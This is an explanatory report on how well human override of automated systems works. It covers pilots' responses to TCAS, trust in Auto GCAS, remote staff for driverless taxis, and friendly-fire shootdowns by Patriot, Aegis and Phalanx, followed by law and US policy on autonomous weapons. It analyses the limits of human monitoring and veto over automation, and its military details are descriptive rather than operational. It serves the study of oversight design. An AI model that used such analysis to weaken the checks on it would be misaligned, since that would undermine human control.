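In the first results, only 38% of aircraft were following the command eight seconds after it was given, and 34% were moving in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), by the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), repeated those figures and described the trend as alarming.

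Much of the apparent disobedience came from the way the researchers measured it. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS orders a climb. The pilot takes the permitted five seconds to react and then pulls up at the expected rate, which changes the vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. After eight seconds, the vertical speed is:

**−2,000 + 3 × 483 ≈ −550 feet per minute**

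The aircraft is still descending, so the first method counted the pilot as doing the opposite of what TCAS ordered, although the response was exactly right. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, added a second method that allows for the reaction time and for how quickly the aircraft can change course:

| Response after 8 seconds | First method | Second method |
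|---|---|---|
| Followed the command | 38% | 55% |
| Responded too weakly or not at all | 24% | 40% |
| Moved in the opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Responded too strongly | 4% | 4% |

The second method is fairer, and IATA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* recommends that airlines use it to monitor their own pilots. Almost no pilots flew the wrong way, but 31% of responses were still too weak, and in another 9% of cases the pilots made no noticeable change. Four more seconds hardly helped, since only 54% were following the command after 12 seconds.

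Pilots also complied less often when a command demanded more of them. They followed about 63% of commands to level off, which only require them to stop climbing or descending, but about 34% of commands to descend and 30% of commands to climb. Of 38 aircraft in level flight that received a command to climb or descend, only two followed it properly and 24 made no noticeable change.

TCAS sometimes strengthens or reverses its first command because the danger has grown. These revised commands are rare and especially urgent, and pilots failed to follow about half of them correctly. Overall, airline pilots followed commands correctly 59% of the time, compared with 40% for business jet pilots.

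Radar data are limited because a reported command may be up to three seconds old and tracking software smooths the aircraft's movements. The effect on safety is harder to measure than compliance. In close encounters where TCAS had ordered a descent, five aircraft that followed the command passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 393 feet, compared with 250 feet for nine that didn't respond and 69 feet for one that moved the wrong way. This is what one would expect if compliance helps, but the samples are tiny.

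The radar study did not investigate the pilots' reasons. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a separate survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of the commands, most often because they could see the other aircraft. That can be a good reason, but a pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or misjudging its path. The 15% can't be compared directly with the radar figures, since pilots who responded weakly may well have believed they had complied.

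TCAS is a favourable case for human intervention because the pilots are trained, the spoken command is clear and there is a single standard response. Even so, around 45% of responses were too weak, absent, excessive or opposite to the command after eight seconds. Operators would probably do worse in an emergency that they also had to detect and diagnose.

### What makes pilots trust an automatic override

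Auto GCAS can save pilots only if they leave it switched on, so its developers needed to know what would make pilots trust it. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, for 20 to 60 minutes each.

Avoiding false alarms mattered most. Before writing the trigger, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers used these flights to work out the nuisance budget, the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic pull-up as a nuisance and the last moment when it can still clear the ground.

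If pilots stop objecting to an automatic pull-up 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft can recover, the computer has 1.5 seconds in which it can act without annoying them or letting the aircraft hit the ground. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots wanted the pull-up to be late and forceful, and that the acceptable time was the same for every aircraft.

Test pilots also trusted Auto GCAS because they had seen it work and it used the same wings-level 5 g pull they had learned. Two arrows on the head-up display move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the limit, which let the pilots anticipate the takeover.

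The arrows show a pilot how close to the ground the aircraft can go, and one who trusts the system too much might use them to fly lower in combat. Lyons and colleagues warn against this kind of misuse but give no evidence that it has happened.

The researchers interviewed only fifteen test pilots, who had helped evaluate the system and knew its limits better than an ordinary squadron would. One of the researchers, Skoog, had also worked on the system for years. The interviews are good evidence of what a knowledgeable pilot looks for in an automatic override, but much weaker evidence of whether other pilots trust it to the right degree.

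### One person and a hundred driverless cars

Remote staff for driverless taxis usually handle problems that allow more time to respond. When the way forward is unclear, a Waymo car sends a question and its camera views to a remote office. A staff member might tell it which lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software then determines how to use the answer, and the car steers and brakes itself throughout.

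The staff advise the car but don't drive it, so a slow or broken connection shouldn't cause a collision. Nobody has to take the controls just after looking up from another task, either. But when the car won't move without an answer, the staff become a bottleneck.

Suppose one person looks after 100 cars, each car calls once every 10 hours, and each call takes 5 minutes. That makes 10 calls an hour, or 50 minutes of work in every 60, so the person is busy 83% of the time. It looks manageable, but calls arrive irregularly and sometimes overlap. If they arrive at random, the average wait before the person picks up is:

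**0.83 × 5 / (2 × (1 − 0.83)) ≈ 12.5 minutes**

A car blocking a junction for that long is a serious nuisance even on an ordinary day. Adding a second person would cut the average wait to under a minute. But this calculation, like the fan-out formulas, assumes that the cars need help independently of one another.

Now suppose a power cut makes all 100 cars call at once. One person needs 500 minutes to answer them, and the last car waits 99 × 5 = 495 minutes, or 8 hours and 15 minutes, before anyone looks at its problem. More staff would shorten the queue, but at a price:

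| Staff on duty | Busy on an ordinary day | Wait for the last car if all 100 call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| 2 | 42% | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| 10 | 8% | 45 minutes |
| 50 | 2% | 5 minutes |

If a company kept 50 people on duty in case many cars called for help at once, they would be idle 98% of the time and have little chance to stay in practice. Increasing the fleet and staff in proportion would not reduce the number of calls per person when every car calls at once. If 1,000 cars call 10 people, each person still has 100 calls to answer.

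During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's remote staff couldn't keep up with the cars' requests. A few days later, Waymo announced a software update for the whole fleet that gives the cars information about which areas have lost power, so that they can pass dead traffic lights more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency plans and its training for firefighters and police.

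Reducing the number of calls shortens the wait for help. If 95 of the 100 cars can manage alone, one person can deal with the other five in 25 minutes, and the last car waits 20 minutes. The update gives the cars more freedom at junctions where the lights are out, so it is an improvement only if they cross those junctions safely. It also addresses only one cause of simultaneous calls. A flood or a mobile network failure could still make many cars ask for help at once.

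A supervisor could also manage the whole fleet instead of answering each car separately. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system itself. During a power cut, one person with the right authority could recognise the common cause and send the same instruction to every affected car. That would take minutes rather than hours, but a mistaken instruction would also reach every car.

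Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A lone employee with 100 calls waiting is in that position.

### What helps, and how well

**Active roles.** Bainbridge suggests, as an untested proposal, that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift to maintain their skills and stay aware of the current situation. She points out that merely giving operators something to do is not enough, since they can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. She also rejects faking computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

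Active checking can also add work without improving safety. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer's.

**Adaptive automation** returns a task to the person from time to time, or when their attention slips. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, tested this approach in a flight simulation similar to the one in the complacency experiment. Some participants did the engine-monitoring task by hand for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never taken over. The study didn't show whether the benefit would last for weeks. An aircraft or a car can also return a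 task to the person only when it is safe.

Practice is the most common remedy, and takeover experiments support it, since drivers respond faster the second time. For TCAS, EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots haven't been told about in advance. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots trained for some of the rarer and more demanding commands only about 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in cases where the crew didn't follow a command, about 5% had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. The survey can't establish that the lack of training caused these failures.

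Drills work best for foreseen emergencies. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies and having them practice solving unfamiliar problems. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which need human intervention least often, may require the most spending on training.

Endsley recommends displays that make the automation's current mode, limits and next action obvious, and that support the person through an unexpected return to manual control. The test pilots' praise for the Auto GCAS arrows fits this advice, but it shows only that they liked the arrows, not how fast they reacted. Bainbridge thought any display would be of limited help, because operators won't watch a screen for a failure they never expect. An alarm can alert them to the failure, but someone then has to notice when the alarm itself has failed.

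For the fastest dangers, the only remedy is for the system to act without waiting for a person. The rescues by Auto GCAS are the best field evidence that this can work. Autopilots could also fly collision-avoidance commands themselves, an option that EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* includes in its chapter on best practice and future development. A car can start braking for a lorry as it alerts the driver.

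Bainbridge set out a rule for choosing between manual and automatic protection. If the process can safely be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down by hand. If a failure develops somewhat faster, a well-practised manual response may gain some time, and automation can carry out any steps the person has no time for. If it develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If the automatic response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the system should not be built.

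## How has human override worked in automated weapons?

Militaries automated air and missile defence early because an attack can leave less time than a person needs to respond. Suppose an anti-ship missile flies just above the waves at 300 m/s. The curve of the Earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is about 25 km away, so the crew has about 83 seconds before it hits. If eight arrive together and the crew takes 15 seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take two minutes.

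Intercepting ballistic missiles is harder still, and Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers the process too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked on the Patriot air-defence system on and off for more than 35 years. He criticises how the army used the system's automation, but accepts that a crew facing many missiles at once may have to leave the firing to the computer.

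### What the operator can halt

Patriot uses management by consent in semi-automatic mode and management by exception in automatic mode. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

The logic behind that mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace. When the army introduced it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Crews did use it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the army was overconfident after the war, despite anecdotal reports that Patriots had nearly engaged friendly aircraft.

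Aegis, a combat system used on US Navy ships and Australia's destroyers, links radars, computers and missiles. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that its settings range from manual control to Auto-Special, in which Aegis fires at any track that matches the crew's preset rules unless somebody stops it. A crew member can block all firing with a switch.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without waiting for approval, though the operator can order it to hold fire. It engages at about 1.5 km, when a missile flying at 300 m/s is five seconds away. The gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to stop a mistaken burst, it can fire up to 150 rounds in that time.

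| System and mode | Who starts the firing | What the operator can halt |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | The operator | The launch, by withholding approval, or the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | The computer | The launch, if there is time, or the missile in flight |
| Aegis, manual | The crew | The launch, by not ordering it |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | The computer, under the crew's rules | All further launches |
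| Phalanx, manual | The operator | The burst, by not ordering it |
| Phalanx, automatic | The computer | The burst, though often only after it has begun |

Phalanx has hit friendly forces both in automatic mode and when a person ordered it to fire. In February 1991 the American frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. In 1996 an officer on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri ordered its Phalanx to fire before an American aircraft towing a practice target was out of the way. The gun shot down the aircraft, but both crew members survived.

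### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were used to stop ballistic missiles. Their crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado with a crew of two was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

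The battery's crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so operators have to look further to know whether a classification is sound. The battery sent the Tornado an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. No reply came, and the crew launched a Patriot missile that killed both airmen instantly.

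The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), concludes that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It adds that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been hard for a crew who believed a missile was about to hit them, especially since the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

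Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The British inquiry estimated about a minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. An operator with a minute might have asked the neighbouring battery about the track, but 10 seconds would barely have been enough to notice the missing IFF reply.

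It is also unclear which kind of override failed. In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so they approved a wrong classification. Hawley's later account implies that Patriot units were in automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew failed to veto an automatic launch.

US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's IFF, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry treated the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. Its broader explanation is more convincing because, although a working IFF would have saved the aircraft, narrower classification rules or a better-connected battery might have saved it too.

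### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that the battery was one of the targets. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

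In Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference created a track for a nonexistent missile. The officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the expected intercept point, the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, which found the F/A-18. Hawley's 2007 report had instead described the aircraft as misclassified, so the cause of the false track remains uncertain.

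If Hawley is right about the order, the new safeguard contributed to the accident. The standby setting was supposed to let people veto a launch, but cancelling standby also gave permission to fire. Separate commands for preparing a launcher and releasing a missile would have prevented that mistake.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the same software or interference misleads both, they may both be wrong almost once in 100, and the second report adds hardly any information.

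An army board of inquiry thought the officer in charge should have aborted the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight. A missile averaging 1,000 m/s would reach a target 20 km away in 20 seconds. In that time, the officer would have had to realise that the launchers had fired, work out that the track was false and order the abort. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

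### What went wrong, and what changed

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Patriot also engaged two friendly aircraft, which made up 18% of its 11 engagements.

The board's explanation is another example of the base-rate problem. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the system misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real threats. The actual number of chances for error was greater, because about 60 batteries were operating and several could detect the same aircraft.

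The causes fall into four groups:

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and a descending aircraft met them | The system reported a ballistic missile, perhaps because of radar interference |
| Identification equipment | The Tornado's IFF probably lost power without warning its crew, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode | Unclear, though the Defense Science Board found that IFF performed very poorly in the war as a whole |
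| Training | Crews practised against generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms | Crews learned drills and trusted the system's classification |
| Command | The battery had poor contact with its headquarters, and planners ignored Patriot positions when setting return routes | The command centre and batteries reinforced each other's error, and an order to prepare may have caused the launch |

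Hawley puts most weight on training and organisation. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't cover this. The army conceded in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to track everything else in the air. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

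He has a stake in this explanation, because he warned the army about automatic mode in 1992 and later led its study of the crews' performance. But the army's own board also criticised "rote drills", and the Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software in conditions that didn't suit it.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. That greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

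The army later added more oversight of firing decisions, changed the software and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications. In 2006 it also tested a larger command post, because two people in a van could no longer manage the job, but errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in the test. Hawley reported that by 2017 training had not become much longer and crew members still left their posts before they were fully proficient.

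The Defense Science Board proposed more operator involvement and control as a remedy. Hawley had recommended much the same in 2004, but by 2017 he thought that supervising a complex automated system reliably was in many respects too much to ask of people.

### When people decide to fire

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. They sent several radio warnings, received no answer, and fired two missiles on the captain's order.

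The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. One operator also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

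In the Tornado case the computer was wrong and the crew believed it. On the Vincennes the computer had the right altitude, but the crew misread or misreported it. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller screen and tell others. Requiring the captain's approval did not help, because he relied on the same false reports.

Aegis was also involved when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had just attacked the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. The two aviators in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

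According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working properly, and the people on watch didn't know. A data link that shares aircraft positions kept failing. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the rest of its group, which left little time to practise together.

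People tried to stop the firing, but the crew ignored or didn't hear their calls. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use "bittersweet", the navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has retrained crews.

Business Insider reports that the Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. In the days after the accident, the navy was examining whether the crew had aborted the second missile by switching off its guidance, according to Fox News. If they did, they may have saved two lives.

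Mistakes of this kind also happen without automated weapons. In Iraq in 2003, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an American officer describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so he gave permission to shoot, and two people on his own side were wounded.

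Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where he thinks judgement matters most, with machines only advising. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, which he considers much simpler. The Tornado is a counterexample, because it was following the published speed and height for its return when the Patriot system misclassified it.

Investigators sometimes need a long time to establish whether a machine or a person was at fault. In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six aviators survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter, which would have had a pilot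 aboard. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* claimed a general consensus that a Patriot was responsible. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that US congressional researchers still classed the losses as friendly fire in September, but that label doesn't identify the weapon. The case is no evidence for or against automation until an inquiry establishes which weapon fired.

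### Drones and uncrewed combat aircraft

Newer weapons give the operator less direct control over the decision. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep humans in control as AI shortens the time to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

**Loitering munitions** circle over an area until they have a target and then crash into it. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator call off an attack and choose another target. Israel Aerospace Industries says its Harop can similarly abort an attack and go back to circling. These descriptions are good evidence that the function exists, but they don't show how often soldiers use it or how late in the dive it still works. Israel Aerospace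 Industries' older Harpy finds and attacks radars by itself after launch, so its operator has to make the important choices beforehand.

**Drones that finish an attack without a link** have become common in Ukraine because both sides jam radio signals. The operator typically selects a target on the video feed, and the drone follows it on its own for the last part of the flight. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of attacks that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Those are wartime estimates, but a gain close to that size would explain why armies accept losing the ability to call off an attack in its final stage.

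Suppose a drone flying at 25 m/s loses contact 500 m from its target. It flies on for 20 seconds, and nobody can stop it if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Ending the drone's permission to attack when contact is lost would avoid that danger, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

It can also be hard to establish whether an operator was in contact with a weapon at all. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that forces in Libya had used weapons, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, said the Kargu needs an operator to order the attack. The panel did not establish that a Kargu had killed anyone while operating by itself.

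**Uncrewed combat aircraft** are designed to fly alongside crewed ones. In an Australian test in December 2025, a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. Boeing says the crew of a separate radar aircraft authorised the shot, which would make it an example of management by consent. Boeing's account does not show whether the crew could have withdrawn permission a few seconds later or despite jamming.

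The US Air Force's two uncrewed prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Air Force officials have said that people will authorise the use of weapons. How much this protects anyone will depend on what the pilot can see. A pilot who is busy flying another aircraft may have only the uncrewed aircraft's classification of the target, which is roughly the information that the crew of the Patriot battery had when it shot down the Tornado.

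### The vetoes nobody counts

The public record is heavily biased towards failures. A mistaken shootdown kills people and usually leads to an inquiry, but when an operator correctly holds fire, the public may never learn that the aircraft was at risk.

The best-known successful refusal involved a warning system rather than a weapon. In 1983, Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles and rated the warning as highly reliable, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* credits him with averting nuclear war and argues that autonomous weapons need a way for people to step back in. The example only partly supports this argument, because Petrov declined to pass on a warning rather than stopping a machine that was about to fire, and other people would still have had to decide whether to launch.

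Smaller cases become known by chance. The AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post during the 2003 war when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" The crews there had been seeing false missile tracks, some of which were friendly aircraft.

Accident records alone don't show how often a human veto works. Suppose crews in one war face 100 false tracks, reject 98 and shoot down two friendly aircraft, so the veto works 98% of the time. In another war, crews face only two false tracks and shoot down both aircraft, so the veto never works, but the accident record is the same. To distinguish the two cases, an armed force would have to log every track that a crew declined to engage and find out later what it was. Investigators recorded the Gettysburg's held shot while studying the two missiles that the ship had fired.

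## Does an emergency override make an autonomous weapon lawful and accountable?

The law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, although no treaty deals with them specifically. Its rules bind the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, so an override helps make a weapon lawful only if it lets those people do what the rules require. The fullest statement of these rules is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

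### What the power to stop can secure

The main rules are distinction, proportionality and precautions. Precautions cover several separate duties, and a stop control helps with some far more than others:

| Duty | What attackers must do | What a supervisor can do with only a stop control |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Stop an attack on a civilian, if the mistake shows in time |
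| Proportionality | Hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Stop an attack that looks excessive, if the supervisor knows who is nearby and what the attack is for |
| Precaution: verifying | Do everything feasible to check the target | Check it during any notice period |
| Precaution: choosing | Pick weapons, methods and times that limit civilian harm | Almost nothing, because somebody chose earlier |
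| Precaution: warning | Warn civilians where circumstances permit | Nothing |
| Precaution: cancelling | Call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | Exactly this |

Suppose a drone is about to attack a lorry carrying ammunition when a bus pulls up beside it. A supervisor who sees the bus can call off the attack. But to judge whether the attack is proportionate, the supervisor must also know how much military advantage destroying the lorry would bring. An officer who helped plan the operation may know that, but an operator who came on shift an hour ago and is watching twenty drones probably won't.

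Someone still has to judge the target and the likely harm before an attack goes ahead. If the supervisor is looking at another screen, that judgement has to come from whoever planned the attack or set the weapon's targeting rules.

Under emergency-only override, the supervisor may step in only for dangers listed in advance. If an air-defence battery's list covers only friendly aircraft and technical faults, an operator who realises that debris from a shot will fall on a crowded market would have no authority to stop the shot, but could have a legal duty to do so. The list therefore has to include every ground on which the law requires an attacker to cancel an attack.

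How much judgement the supervisor needs depends on the target. A missile skimming the open sea towards a warship is clearly a military objective, and there are usually few civilians near it. The main difficulty is confirming that the track is a missile. People are much harder to classify, because whether an attack on them is lawful can depend on what they are doing at that moment. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

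### What the American directive requires

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It doesn't require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, and the phrase appears nowhere in the 2023 revision.

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons under certain conditions, chiefly that their design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Approving every shot would meet this requirement, but choosing the type of target and the area before launch might also meet it.

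The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement, but criticised the department for missing a chance to clarify it. American officials have defended the flexibility because the right amount of judgement differs between a gun used as a ship's last defence and a drone hunting tanks. That is a good reason not to set one level for every weapon, but it doesn't explain why the directive offers no method for working out the level for a particular weapon.

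The directive's definitions depend mainly on who selects the target:

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | End an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Possibly nothing |

An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a certain model. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) goes through the other changes line by line.

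The directive comes closer to requiring an off switch than to requiring approval for each attack. Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But the directive sets no time limit for doing so and gives no figure for "unacceptable" damage.

A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre reads the new wording to mean that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The revision also relaxed the standard of proof. Testing previously had to "ensure" that a weapon met these requirements, but now it must "provide sufficient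 confidence" that it does.

The 2023 text has no separate rule for a lost communications link. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. "Minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission.

The answer depends partly on how the weapon is classified. If a drone loses contact and flies on to a target its operator selected, it is still semi-autonomous. If its designers intend it to pick a new target after losing contact, it has an autonomous mode, and the stricter rules for autonomous weapons apply.

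### Which weapons skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons in two situations, provided that they select only equipment as targets:

- They defend a base or vehicle with people in it against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number.
- They defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels that are already deployed.

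Phalanx on a crewed warship fits the first description. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. All of these weapons must still undergo testing and a legal review and meet the requirement for human judgement.

Restricting the targets to equipment still leaves people at risk. In 2003, a Patriot battery mistook the Tornado for a missile and killed its crew. The directive also allows autonomous weapons that target people, provided they receive senior approval.

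Under the 2012 version, an exempt weapon had to be in the same place as the people it was defending. Scharre points out that someone there could physically shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition, so a supervisor may now be far away, and an enemy can disable the override by jamming the link. The department can also put a supervised weapon like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior review.

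The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the old rules, the senior officials responsible had to request the waiver together, but now one of them can do so alone. The requirement for human judgement still applies when the review is waived.

The directive also binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

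### American policy since April 2026

In April 2026 the US military approved, but did not publish, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out its procedures for deciding what to strike. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then intervene only when needed, instead of approving each action first. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

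The same chapter warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It describes a possible future, so it is weak evidence of what any weapon does today.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This seems inconsistent with the automatic modes of Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx, unless the department doesn't count those older systems as AI.

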